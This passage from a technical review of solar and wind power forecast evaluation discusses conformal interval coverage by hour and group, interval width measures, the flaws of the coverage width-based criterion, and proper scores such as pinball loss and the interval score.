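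In *Transfer Learning with Conformalized Quantile Regression for Solar PV Forecasting* (2026), Abdullah and Faruk measured coverage over a whole December, nights included, for a simulated 10 kW rooftop plant near Dhaka. Their best model's 90% intervals contained 94.3% of outcomes overall, but only 77% at 7 a.m., 70% at 8 a.m. and 80% at 9 a.m., compared with 100% in the early afternoon. With about 30 days for each clock hour, the standard error is 5.5 percentage points, so the 8 a.m. figure is hard to attribute to chance, but the 9 a.m. figure could be due to chance. Another of their models covered 84.2% of outcomes overall, which they attribute mainly to the morning hours. However, the morning figures they list for it, 87 to 90%, are all above that average, so most of the shortfall must have arisen at other times.

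Most recent solar papers separate day from night. *State-Matched Sequence Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrates and scores its intervals using only hours when the sun is above the horizon. *Horizon-specific Expert Fusion for Photovoltaic Power Forecasting* (2026) bases its main results on hours when the sun is at least five degrees above the horizon and reports results for all hours separately. *Efficient Deep Learning for Short-Term Solar Irradiance Time Series Forecasting* (2025) scores night hours separately to check that the models predict zero. The choice of hours also affects the scores of point forecasts. In *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting*, the same model had a mean absolute error of 5.2% of capacity over all hours and 12.0% in daylight.

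Some papers define night by power output instead of the sun's position. In their 2025 paper on context-aware conformal prediction, Moradi and colleagues score only hours with nonzero generation. For a whole region's fleet, these are nearly the same as the daylight hours. At a single plant, this rule has the same drawback as Mayer and colleagues' removal of daytime zeros, because it drops hours that the intervals may well have missed. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting and Operations through Probabilistic Forecast Aggregation* (2025) also leaves out hours near sunrise and sunset when output is below 4% of capacity.

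Filters of this kind can make a forecast look better than it is, because the intervals are often worst at dawn and dusk. In *CoCopula*, Moradi and colleagues found that forecasts for single plants fell well short of their nominal coverage around sunrise and sunset, and that the combined fleet forecast got worse in the same hours. *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* (2022) warns against neglecting the first and last hours of daylight, which can be very important for energy management. It adds that the real reason for excluding them is often poor measurement.

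### What no method can guarantee

Separating day from night still leaves clear days pooled with cloudy ones, and an evaluator could go on dividing. Let x be everything the forecaster knows when issuing an interval C(x). Two guarantees are possible in principle:

overall: P(y is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α, averaged over all situations

conditional: P(y is in C(x) | x) ≥ 1 − α, in every situation x

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage overall if the hours are exchangeable. Adapting a result by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, Vovk (2012) proved in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that no useful method can guarantee coverage in each situation whatever the true distribution. A method with that guarantee must, with a probability of at least 1 − α, issue an infinitely long interval in almost every situation that has no chance of recurring exactly.

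Suppose tomorrow's predicted wind, temperature and pressure at a wind farm, to the last decimal, match no hour in the archive. Suppose also that there is a second world, identical except that output is always 3 MW when the weather is very close to tomorrow's prediction. If that range of weather is narrow enough, the archives of the two worlds will almost certainly be the same. The method's coverage guarantee must hold in the second world, so its interval for tomorrow must contain 3 MW at least 90% of the time. The method uses the same archive in the real world, so the interval must contain 3 MW just as often there. The same argument works for every other output. The interval won't be infinite, because a wind farm's output is limited, but on average it must span at least 90% of the range from zero to capacity.

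A forecaster who issues 0 to 100 MW in a random 90% of hours, and an impossible range in the rest, meets the conditional guarantee even though the forecasts are worthless. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) mention a method of this kind in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* and call it meaningless.

Barber and colleagues also examined a weaker guarantee, which covers only groups that make up at least a share δ of all cases. A forecaster can meet it by issuing wider intervals. Suppose δ is 10% and the forecaster issues 99% intervals, which miss 1% of all hours. Even if every miss falls in the same tenth of the hours, the miss rate there is only 10%, so coverage is still 90%. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, however, 99% intervals are 57% wider than 90% intervals. They proved that no method can do essentially better than this, because the guarantee must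 hold for every conceivable group of the required size, however contrived.

These theorems rule out guarantees that need no assumptions about the distribution, but good conditional coverage is still possible. A forecaster who assumes that similar weather leads to similar output can learn from similar hours. If that assumption is true, the conditional coverage can approach the nominal level with enough data.

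### Calibrating and checking by group

A forecaster can guarantee coverage in each group if the list of groups is limited and fixed in advance. Vovk's version of conformal prediction calculates a separate margin for each group from past hours in that group. If the hours are exchangeable, coverage in every group is then at least the nominal level. When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues' method gives each hour the largest margin of any group it belongs to. Coverage can still vary within a group, so a guarantee for cloudy mornings doesn't ensure the same coverage for the foggy ones among them.

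More groups also mean fewer past hours in each. *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting* groups solar irradiance by clock hour and wind speed by how much its seven models disagree (low, medium or high). A group with fewer than 30 calibration cases uses the margin for all hours instead. Even with 30 cases, each end of a 90% interval depends on the largest of the 30 scaled errors, so a single unusual hour can set it. Grouping by clock hour also mixes seasons. In the Netherlands, one of the paper's four sites, 6 a.m. is light in June and dark in December, so coverage in the dark hours can hide a shortfall in the light ones.

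Moradi and colleagues' 2025 method weights past hours by how closely they resemble the hour ahead, so it needs no fixed boundaries. It compares hours by recent output, time of day and year, weather forecast, and position between sunrise and sunset. Their theoretical argument assumes that the hours fall into a few recurring regimes, that past errors within a regime are approximately exchangeable, and that the known conditions identify the regime. Under these assumptions, conditional coverage approaches the nominal level as the number of hours in each regime grows.

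They tested the method on day-ahead solar forecasts for 1,149 American sites and three regional fleets. At single sites, the original 90% intervals contained on average between 48% and 71% of outcomes, depending on the region. Ordinary conformal prediction, with one margin for all hours, raised this to between 89% and 91%, close to the target. But when they checked the fleets' 80% intervals hour by hour, the intervals from the methods they compared with their own tended to contain too few outcomes in the early morning and evening and too many around midday. The weighted method's coverage stayed close to 80% throughout the day, slightly above it at midday and slightly below it in the early morning and evening. For the fleet of the Southwest Power Pool, in the central United States, the weighted method widened the intervals in the morning and evening and often narrowed them at midday.

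This is good evidence that a single margin is inadequate for solar power. It is weaker evidence of conditional coverage in general, because the method could use the time of day to select similar hours. A harder test would group the hours by something the method had not used, such as the difference between two weather models' forecasts.

Checking coverage by group runs into the same shortage of data. A year has about 4,400 daylight hours. If they are split into 12 equal groups, the standard error of each group's coverage is 1.6 percentage points for 90% intervals when the hours are independent, and larger when misses cluster. With 20 groups and a test that wrongly rejects 5% of the time, a perfect forecaster will fail in one group on average. Checking a few groups chosen in advance is therefore more informative than searching through many for the worst one.

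### Selecting hours by their outcome

The missed energy at the two British wind farms showed why an evaluator has to group hours by what the forecaster knew in advance. This includes predicted wind speed, ensemble spread, lead time and the sun's position, but not the wind speed that actually occurred.

In the thought experiment of Gneiting and colleagues, the outcome exceeds 2.33 on 5% of days. The table compares the coverage of 90% intervals on those days with their coverage on days when μ is 2. It also includes a forecaster who knows μ but adds 1 to both ends of every ideal interval.

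| Forecaster | All days | Days with μ = 2 | Days with an outcome in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Climatological | 90% | 63% | 0% |
| Ideal, with 1 added | 74% | 74% | 94% |

On extreme days, the ideal forecaster appears to fail and the one who always exaggerates appears to excel. An outcome is usually extreme because the mean was high that day and chance pushed the outcome further up. An evaluator who selects extreme outcomes therefore selects days with an upward push that nobody could have predicted. The 60% results from this selection, not from a fault in the forecast.

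Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, with two-thirds of the variance unpredictable, and compared a perfect forecaster with an "extremist" who adds 2.5 to every forecast. Over all outcomes, the perfect forecaster's mean absolute error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.16 against 1.35. Scores for whole distributions reversed in the same way. A forecaster who expects to be judged only after a disaster therefore has a reason to predict one every day.

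The effect also occurs outside the extremes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023), using a shop's strawberry sales as its example, finds that sorting forecasts by outcome biases the evaluation even if the forecasts are calibrated. The bias shrinks as the outcome becomes more predictable. Lerch and colleagues found that the perfect forecaster ranked first again on the extreme cases when little of the variance was due to chance. The bias should therefore be smaller for forecasts ten minutes ahead than for forecasts for the next day.

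Ramps, which are large and rapid changes in output, are a common situation in renewable energy. *Single-stage joint diffusion of sky images and clear-sky index* (2026) compares the coverage of 90% intervals for solar irradiance during ramps and at other times. One method's coverage fell from 85% outside ramps to 64% during them, while that of the paper's own method fell only from 63% to 61%. The other method still contained a larger share of outcomes in both groups, so the smaller drop doesn't mean the paper's method had better coverage. If the measured irradiance determines what counts as a ramp, even a perfect forecaster's coverage would fall during ramps, so the drop alone doesn't show that a method handles them badly.

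Lerch and colleagues point out that grouping hours by the forecast itself avoids the problem. An evaluator interested in ramps can select all the hours for which the forecaster, or a separate weather model, gave a high probability of a ramp, including those when no ramp followed. To evaluate forecasts of extreme output, they recommend scores that give more weight to that part of the forecast distribution but still include every hour.

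## Interval width, sharpness and attempts to combine them with coverage

A forecaster can raise the coverage of any group of hours simply by widening the intervals. An evaluator therefore has to measure width as well, usually by its average over the N hours of the test:

mean width = (1/N) Σ (uₜ − lₜ)

If the interval is 20 to 60 MW at noon and 30 to 50 MW at one o'clock, the mean width over the two hours is 30 MW.

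### What to divide the width by

Evaluators usually normalise the mean width to compare farms of different sizes. Some divide it by rated capacity. Others divide it by R, the difference between the highest and lowest observed output, as *A WT-LUBE-PSO-CWC Wind Power Probabilistic Forecasting Model for Prediction Interval Construction* does (Bazionis, Kousounadis-Knudsen and colleagues, 2021). Engineering papers call the second version PINAW ("prediction interval normalised average width") or NMPIW.

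The choice of divisor can greatly change the reported width. Suppose a 100 MW farm has 90% intervals with a mean width of 24 MW, or 24% of capacity. In a windy winter when output ranged from 0 to 96 MW, PINAW would be 25%. In a calm month when output ranged from 0 to 48 MW, the same mean width would give a PINAW of 50%. R depends only on the hours with the highest and lowest output, so a single gust or faulty meter reading can alter it. It also never shrinks as the test gets longer. Methods compared within one test share the same divisor, so their ranking is unaffected, but PINAW is a poor basis for comparing different papers.

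Two other conventions affect the mean width. If a solar plant's intervals average 24% of capacity by day and have zero width at night, including the dark hours halves the mean to 12%. Some methods, such as persistence at the two British wind farms, produce intervals that extend below zero or above capacity. Cutting them off at both limits narrows them without excluding any outcomes, so an evaluator should do this for every method or for none.

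### Sharpness and resolution

Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, and its usual measure is the mean width of the prediction intervals. Gneiting and colleagues stress that it depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can calculate it before the outcomes occur. In their thought experiment, sharpness distinguishes forecasters whose PIT histograms look alike. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals are 3.29 units wide on average, compared with 3.62 for Hamill's forecaster, 3.68 for the unfocused one and 4.65 for the climatological one.

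Resolution is the ability to give different forecasts in different conditions, which climatology lacks. A forecaster can be sharp without resolution. For example, someone who predicts 39 to 41 MW every day is very sharp, but the actual output will nearly always fall outside that interval.

Among forecasters with the same coverage, resolution usually makes narrower intervals possible. Suppose half the days at a wind farm are settled and half unsettled. Errors follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 5 MW on settled days and 15 MW on unsettled ones. Three forecasters centre their 90% intervals on the same point forecast but choose the widths differently:

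| Forecaster | Width, settled days | Width, unsettled days | Mean width | Coverage, settled days | Coverage, unsettled days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive: 90% coverage on both kinds of day | 16.4 MW | 49.3 MW | 32.9 MW | 90% | 90% |
| Fixed: one width for all days | 38.4 MW | 38.4 MW | 38.4 MW | 100% | 80% |
| Width-minimising: smallest mean width with 90% coverage overall | 20.4 MW | 42.2 MW | 31.3 MW | 96% | 84% |

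All three forecasters have 90% coverage overall, with 5% of outcomes below the interval and 5% above it. The adaptive forecaster's intervals are 14% narrower on average than the fixed ones. The width-minimising forecaster's are narrower still, because it provides too much coverage on settled days, when extra coverage adds little width, and too little on unsettled days, when it would add a lot. Someone who compared only overall coverage and mean width would choose this forecaster, even though its intervals miss the outcome on 16% of unsettled days.

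Some papers therefore also measure how much the widths vary. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the widths divided by their mean, as a simple proxy for how well intervals adapt. Bazionis and colleagues prefer the root-mean-square width to the mean because it gives more weight to wide intervals. These two measures pull in opposite directions, since

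root-mean-square width = mean width × √(1 + coefficient of variation²)

If two methods have the same mean interval width, the one whose widths vary more looks better by the coefficient of variation and worse by the root-mean-square width.

A method whose interval widths vary does not necessarily widen them at the right times. Of the three methods that Gneiting and colleagues tested at the Stateline wind farm, persistence had the most variable widths. It builds its distribution from the 19 most recent errors, so its 90% interval runs from the smallest to the largest of them. A single large error can keep the interval wide for 19 hours, regardless of the weather that follows. To test whether the variation is useful, an evaluator has to check coverage separately for narrow and wide intervals.

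### Maximising sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues propose choosing among forecasters by maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Among forecasts that agree with the outcomes, the most concentrated is best. They conjecture that pursuing this goal is equivalent to seeking the ideal forecast.

Whether the conjecture holds depends on how strict the calibration is. Gneiting and colleagues themselves showed that a flat PIT histogram is not enough for it to hold, using an example of two days that differ in uncertainty. If the true standard deviations are 10 and 2.5 MW, for instance, their method can give forecasts with standard deviations of 7.9 and 4.0 MW. The histogram is still flat because overconfidence on the more uncertain day offsets underconfidence on the other. Yet the total variance of the forecasts is 26% below that of the true distributions, so the forecasts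 count as sharper.

*Evaluating density forecasts* (Tsyplakov, 2011) showed that the principle holds for auto-calibrated forecasts, which are calibrated within each group of days that share a forecast. The argument relies on proper scores, which a forecaster cannot improve on average by issuing anything other than the true distribution. The expected score of an auto-calibrated forecast equals the score that the forecast itself implies, which depends only on how concentrated the forecast is. The ideal forecaster has the best expected score, so it must also be the sharpest.

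Sharpness in this proof means concentration as measured by a proper score. Mean interval width can rank forecasters differently. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 MW on 95% of days and 20 MW on the 5% that are stormy. A forecaster who recognises the stormy days issues 90% intervals that average 6.4 MW in width. Another can't tell the days apart and applies the pooled distribution of errors every day. Both are auto-calibrated, but the second forecaster's intervals are only 3.8 MW wide, because the 10% of outcomes they may miss can include nearly all the stormy days. They contain the outcome on 8% of stormy days.

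### Comparing widths in practice

A more common difficulty is that no real forecasts are exactly calibrated. If one method's 90% intervals contain 91% of outcomes and another's contain 88%, some of the difference in width comes from the difference in coverage. Tsyplakov notes that perfect auto-calibration can be difficult or even infeasible, which makes the principle hard to apply.

The Stateline test shows how much this can matter. Its third method, the regime-switching model, also uses readings from two nearby weather towers and fits a separate model to each wind regime. Widths are in metres per second:

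| Method | Coverage of 50% intervals | Mean width of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Mean width of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50.9% | 2.63 | 89.2% | 7.51 |
| Autoregressive | 55.6% | 2.74 | 90.4% | 6.55 |
| Regime-switching | 51.2% | 2.20 | 88.4% | 5.31 |

Evaluators often plot mean width against nominal level, with one curve for each method. A lower curve means sharper forecasts. Here the regime-switching curve would be lowest at both levels. The persistence and autoregressive curves would cross, because persistence is sharper at 50% but less sharp at 90%.

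The crossing is probably due to miscalibration. The autoregressive 50% intervals are too wide for their nominal level. If errors near the ends of the intervals roughly follow a bell curve, narrowing these intervals to contain exactly 50% of outcomes would reduce their mean width to about 2.4. The same correction would reduce the mean width for persistence only to about 2.6, so the autoregressive model would be sharper at both levels. The regime-switching model's 90% intervals contain too few outcomes, and correcting them would increase their mean width from 5.31 to about 5.6, which is still much narrower than the other methods' intervals.

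An evaluator can make a similar comparison by plotting mean width against empirical coverage instead of the nominal level. In *CoCopula*, Moradi and colleagues do this for solar fleets at nominal levels from 50% to 95%. Among methods that build a fleet forecast from single-plant forecasts, theirs had the narrowest intervals at a given coverage. It nearly matched fleet forecasts that they calibrated directly.

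Such a plot compares widths more fairly, but it doesn't show when intervals are mislabelled. A method whose 90% intervals contain only 80% of outcomes appears on the plot as a sound source of 80% intervals, while its users still believe they have 90% intervals. The width-minimising forecaster would also look best on the plot, because it uses overall coverage. Gneiting and colleagues recommend also showing the spread of the widths, with a box plot for each method that marks the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles.

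### The coverage width-based criterion

Comparing two numbers for each method is awkward when one method has better coverage and another has narrower intervals. Abbas Khosravi and co-authors proposed a single number, the coverage width-based criterion (CWC), in which lower is better:

CWC = normalised mean width × (1 + γ e^(η(1 − α − empirical coverage)))

Here γ is 1 if empirical coverage is below the nominal level and 0 otherwise, so the CWC equals the width when coverage is sufficient. The user chooses η, which sets how steeply the penalty grows. Khosravi and co-authors suggested 50.

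They also used the criterion to train neural networks. In lower upper bound estimation (LUBE), a network outputs the two ends of the interval, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to minimize the CWC. This requires no assumption about the distribution of errors. Khosravi and Nahavandi (2013), in *Combined nonparametric prediction intervals for wind power generation*, applied LUBE to wind power and combined the intervals from several networks.

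With η = 50, the criterion multiplies the width of a 90% interval by these factors:

| Empirical coverage | Factor |
|---|---|
| 90% or more | 1 |
| 89.9% | 2.1 |
| 89% | 2.6 |
| 88% | 3.7 |
| 85% | 13 |
| 80% | 149 |

The factor more than doubles as soon as coverage falls below the nominal level. In a test of 1,000 hours, one extra miss can lower coverage from 90% to 89.9% and double the score. A smaller η would make the penalty grow more slowly but would not remove this jump. Even a perfect forecaster's coverage falls below the nominal level by chance in about half of all tests. If misses cluster so that the standard error is 2.3 percentage points, a perfect forecaster whose coverage is one standard error below 90% has a CWC about four times as high as one whose coverage is just above 90%.

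Applying the formula to the Stateline results gives a strange ranking. At the 90% level, the autoregressive model scores 6.6, the regime-switching model 17.1 and persistence 18.7. (Dividing the widths by R would scale all three scores equally.) The regime-switching model, which Gneiting and colleagues rank first overall, scores only slightly better than persistence. But widening its intervals by about 5% would bring its coverage to 90% and cut its score to about 5.6, the best of the three. At the 50% level, all three methods have sufficient coverage, so only width counts, and the autoregressive model falls from first place to last.

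*Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019), a paper on wind power, gives another example. The criterion ranked one set of intervals, with a score of 0.300, ahead of a much narrower set with similar coverage, which scored 1.212. The paper proposes a revised formula.

Bazionis and colleagues identified a different flaw while training a network. If every interval shrinks to a single point, the width is zero, and so is the CWC, whatever the penalty. The best possible score then goes to a point forecast that almost never matches the outcome. They replaced the multiplication by an addition:

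revised CWC = normalised root-mean-square width + γ e^(η(1 − α − empirical coverage))

This removes the reward for zero width but can favour very wide intervals instead. The penalty is greater than 1 whenever coverage is below the nominal level. An interval covering the whole observed range has a normalised width of 1 and incurs no penalty, so it scores 1. It therefore beats every method whose coverage is even slightly too low, however narrow and well placed that method's intervals are.

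### The counterexample of Pinson and Tastu

Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*, showed that the CWC can rank a useless forecaster above a perfect one even when both have exactly the right coverage. They took outcomes between 0 and 1 that are independent of one another and always have the same density:

g(x) = 12(x − ½)²

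The density is zero in the middle and highest at the two ends, a little like the output of a wind farm that is often idle or at full power. The probability of an outcome of x or less is

G(x) = 4(x − ½)³ + ½

Setting G(x) to 0.05 and 0.95 gives the perfect central 90% interval, [0.017, 0.983]. Its width is 0.966 and its coverage is exactly 90%, so there is no penalty and the CWC is 0.966.

Like the forecaster who issues 0 to 100 MW in a random 90% of hours, the other forecaster issues the interval [0, 1] with a probability of 90% and the single point 0.5 otherwise. Coverage is again 90%, so the CWC is the mean width, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. By this criterion, the random forecaster scores better than the perfect one.

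The result does not depend on η, because neither forecaster incurs a penalty. The additive version has the same fault, because the random forecaster's root-mean-square width is √0.9, or 0.949, which is still below 0.966.

Day-to-day changes in uncertainty are enough to cause problems with the CWC, even without an unusual density or randomly chosen intervals. The density does matter for random switching between wide and narrow intervals, which would not help if every outcome came from the same bell curve, because each extra megawatt of width would add less coverage than the one before. But in the example with settled and unsettled days, the errors follow bell curves and nobody uses random numbers. The width-minimising forecaster still has a lower CWC than the adaptive one, in proportion to their mean widths of 31.3 and 32.9 MW. Training a network to minimise the CWC therefore favours too little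 coverage on unsettled days if the network can recognise them.

### The exchange of 2014

Pinson and Tastu commented on two wind power papers that had used the CWC to compare forecasting methods. They concluded that the quality of the results was hard to judge, and noted that simple proper scores already existed, such as one inspired by Robert Winkler's 1972 work. Their counterexample shows that the CWC could not establish how the methods ranked, though the papers' rankings may still be right.

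Wan, Xu and colleagues (2014) published a separate one-page comment, *Discussion of “Combined Nonparametric Prediction Intervals for Wind Power Generation”*. Several of them also wrote *Optimal prediction intervals of wind power generation* (2014) with Pinson, so the two groups of critics were not fully independent. That paper states that the CWC cannot accurately measure the overall skill of intervals. Its method trains a network on a different composite, the sum of the absolute coverage error and the normalised interval score, a proper score that depends on how far each outcome fell outside its interval. In the long run, the true quantiles minimise both terms and therefore their sum, so this composite avoids the fault that Pinson and Tastu found. The coverage term still adds noise in a short test.

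Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) replied in a two-page closure. According to its abstract, the closure analyses how the CWC affected the quality of the intervals in their two papers and discusses other ways to construct and evaluate intervals. Such an analysis could show that the published intervals were sound, but it could not answer the general objection, because the counterexample follows directly from the formula and holds for every η. Discussing alternatives is reasonable, but it doesn't defend the CWC. In 2016, Kavousi-Fard, Khosravi and Nahavandi used a new cost function based on fuzzy logic for wind power intervals (*A new fuzzy-based combined prediction interval for wind power forecasting*).

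### Use of the criterion in 2025 and 2026

Researchers were still using the CWC in 2025, alongside coverage and PINAW, to assess wind speed intervals for 10 to 120 minutes ahead. They also continue to train neural networks on other combinations of coverage and width. *Large width penalization for neural network-based prediction interval estimation* (2024), which uses solar irradiance data, describes the CWC as one of several such training losses and proposes a loss that penalises large widths. In a journal version, Amnuaypongsa, Wangdee and Songsiri (2025) connect the intervals to the amount of standby generation a power system needs.

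Other recent papers don't use the CWC. *CoCopula* reports coverage, mean width and the interval score. Li et al. (2025), in a wind power paper in *Energy*, list the average interval score, coverage deviation, average width and CRPS among their measures. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* mentions the CWC but finds that the interval score better fits its requirements, including a penalty that grows with the distance of a miss. The CWC ignores that distance, so a miss by 1 MW counts the same as a miss by 30 MW. These papers are too few to show how common the CWC is, but they do show that researchers in the field now have established alternatives.

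Outside wind and solar power, *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) uses the CWC as its primary metric. In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) compared 13 metrics on 26 datasets, none from wind or solar power, and found the CWC the most reliable. In one group of tests, they simulated predictions with known uncertainty, distorted them, and recorded whether each metric worsened by at least 3%. The CWC detected the distortions more consistently than the other metrics, while proper scores often missed them.

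The 3% threshold favours the CWC. One of the distortions reduced every stated standard deviation by 10%, which lowers the coverage of 95% intervals from 95% to 92.2% if errors are normally distributed. With η = 50, the CWC rises to about 4.5 times its previous value, while the interval score rises by only 2.2%. Under this threshold, the CWC passes and the interval score fails, although both metrics moved in the right direction. The CWC responds so strongly largely because it jumps at the nominal level, and this jump also makes it very sensitive to chance.

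Wibbeke and colleagues also distorted the predictions by multiplying them by 0.9, and most proper scores improved on some datasets. They treat this as a flaw in the scores. However, they had generated each prediction by adding random noise to the true value, and shrinking noisy predictions can bring them closer to the truth, so the improvement may have been real.

The benchmark tested whether metrics detect damage to a forecast. It didn't test whether a forecaster could lower the CWC by issuing worse intervals, as Pinson and Tastu had demonstrated, and it doesn't cite them. Wibbeke and colleagues do warn that the CWC depends on the choice of η, evaluates only one nominal level and can miss local faults that cancel out. They recommend instead the expected normalised calibration error, which groups forecasts by their stated standard deviation and compares it with the typical size of the actual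 errors in each group.

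## Pinball loss and the interval score

A forecaster can improve their CWC score by issuing intervals they know to be wrong. Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters cannot, on average, improve it this way.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule S(P, y) gives a forecast P a penalty once the outcome y is known, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that the outcome follows the distribution Q but issues P. The penalty they should expect, written S(P, Q), is the average of S(P, y) over outcomes drawn from Q. The rule is proper if

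S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for all P and Q

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Under a proper rule, no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the honest one. Under a strictly proper rule, every other forecast has a higher one. The stricter version matters because a rule that gives every forecast a penalty of zero is proper but useless. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards, which reverses the inequality. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that most recent work uses penalties.

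Likewise, a score for a forecast of a single quantile must give the lowest expected penalty when the forecaster states the true quantile. Statisticians often call such a score "consistent".

Propriety matters even if every forecaster is honest, because people also use scores to tune their models. Gneiting and Raftery demonstrated this with 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest, made 48 hours ahead. Each forecast was a bell curve centred on the mean of five weather-model runs, with a standard deviation of r times the spread of the runs. The typical error was 1.55 times the typical spread, so r had to be greater than 1. Four proper scores were best at values of r between 1.62 and 2.41. They also tried an intuitive but improper score, the probability that the forecast gave to pressures within one millibar of the outcome. This score was best at r = 0.02, which implies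 a standard deviation of about 0.04 millibars, even though the typical error was 3.3 millibars.

A proper score ensures that no forecast beats the true distribution on average, but only on new data. In Lindgren (2026), *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, a model fitted to 20 simulated observations scored better on them than the true distribution did (0.94 against 1.00, where lower is better). On 2,000 new observations, the model scored worse, at 1.51 against 1.08. Different proper scores can also rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out.

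Rescaling a proper score can also make it improper. Gneiting and Raftery note that this generally happens with skill scores, which measure the fractional improvement of a forecast's score over that of a reference forecast. However, Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that for one common skill score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

### Pinball loss

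Pinball loss is the usual proper score for a quantile forecast q at level τ:

- if y ≥ q, the loss is τ(y − q);
- if y < q, the loss is (1 − τ)(q − y).

For a 5% quantile of 20 MW, an output of 30 MW gives a loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, while an output of 10 MW gives a loss of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. The loss per megawatt is 19 times as large when output falls below the quantile, which discourages the forecaster from setting the quantile too high. At τ = 0.5, errors in both directions are weighted equally and the loss is half the absolute error.

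To see why the true quantile is the best forecast, let the output have density f and distribution function F. The expected loss from stating q is

E(q) = (1 − τ) ∫ (q − y) f(y) dy over y < q, plus τ ∫ (y − q) f(y) dy over y > q

Raising q slightly increases the loss at a rate of 1 − τ if the output is below q, which has probability F(q). It reduces the loss at a rate of τ if the output is above q, which has probability 1 − F(q). The limits of the integrals also move, but this adds nothing because the loss is zero at y = q. Therefore

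E′(q) = (1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ

The derivative is zero when F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the τ quantile. The second derivative is f(q), which is never negative, so this is a minimum. If the density is positive there, the minimum is unique.

The pinball loss still works when output has a spike at zero, which can push a perfect forecaster's coverage above the nominal level. Suppose the chance of no output is 20% and the forecaster has to state the 5% quantile. For any q below zero, F(q) is 0, so the derivative is −0.05 and raising q reduces the expected loss. From zero upwards, F(q) is at least 0.2, so the derivative is at least 0.15 and raising q increases the expected loss. The best forecast is therefore zero, which is the true 5% quantile. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, make the same point about data with such spikes in general. Tests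 like Christoffersen's will eventually reject a perfect forecaster, but comparisons by a proper score remain valid.

Published pinball losses can't be compared directly unless they use the same scale. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (2026), for example, includes an extra factor of 2, which doubles its losses but doesn't change any ranking.

### The interval score

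For a central interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α, the interval score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y < l

IS = (u − l) if l ≤ y ≤ u

IS = (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y > u

Many papers call it the Winkler score. It equals 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses of the two ends, where l is the quantile forecast at level α/2 and u the one at level 1 − α/2. If the output falls inside the interval, the sum of the losses is

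(α/2)(y − l) + (α/2)(u − y) = (α/2)(u − l)

and multiplying by 2/α leaves the width. If the output is above u, the sum is

(α/2)(y − l) + (1 − α/2)(y − u) = (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u)

and multiplying by 2/α gives the width plus the penalty. The case below l is the mirror image. Since each pinball loss is lowest on average at the true quantile, the interval score is lowest on average when both ends are right.

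For the 90% interval of 20 to 60 MW, α is 0.1 and 2/α is 20:

| Output | Width plus penalty | Pinball loss of the 20 MW end | Pinball loss of the 60 MW end | 20 × sum of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 MW | 40 + 20 × 8 = 200 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 200 |
| 55 MW | 40 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 40 |
| 70 MW | 40 + 20 × 10 = 240 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 240 |

The multiplier is 20 so that the best upper end is the 95% quantile. Moving the upper end from 60 to 61 MW adds 1 to the score in every case and subtracts 20 if the output is above 61 MW. This improves the expected score only if the chance of a higher output exceeds one in twenty. The same reasoning puts the lower end at the 5% quantile. Because each end is judged separately, too many misses on one side can't make up for too few on the other, although they can in a count of coverage.

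In their 2025 paper on context-aware conformal prediction, Moradi and colleagues describe the score as a combination of coverage and width. This fairly describes its purpose, but the formula uses the distance of each miss instead of coverage. An output of 61 MW would score 60 and an output of 90 MW would score 640, though each counts as one miss when calculating coverage.

The mean interval score is also the sum of three parts: the mean width, the mean penalty for outputs below the interval and the mean penalty for outputs above it. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) describes this split for forecasts of when an event will happen. For a wind farm, the split would show whether a poor score came from wide intervals, outputs below them or outputs above them.

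An evaluator can construct other proper scores for central intervals by weighting the two pinball losses differently, for instance because a shortfall of power costs more than a surplus. Another way is to replace q and y in the loss with g(q) and g(y), where g is any strictly increasing function. Brehmer and Gneiting proved that the interval score is essentially the only proper score that stays the same when the same amount is added to the interval and the outcome, and that treats misses above and below alike. Both properties are conveniences, and a user with unequal costs for shortfalls and surpluses has a good reason to drop the second.

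### Rescoring forecasters who game the width

In Pinson and Tastu's counterexample, the CWC ranked the perfect interval below a forecast that was the whole range [0, 1] nine times in ten and the single point 0.5 otherwise. The interval score reverses this ranking. The perfect interval has a width of 0.966, and the few outcomes outside it lie very close to its ends, so the average penalty adds only 0.017 and the expected score is about 0.98.

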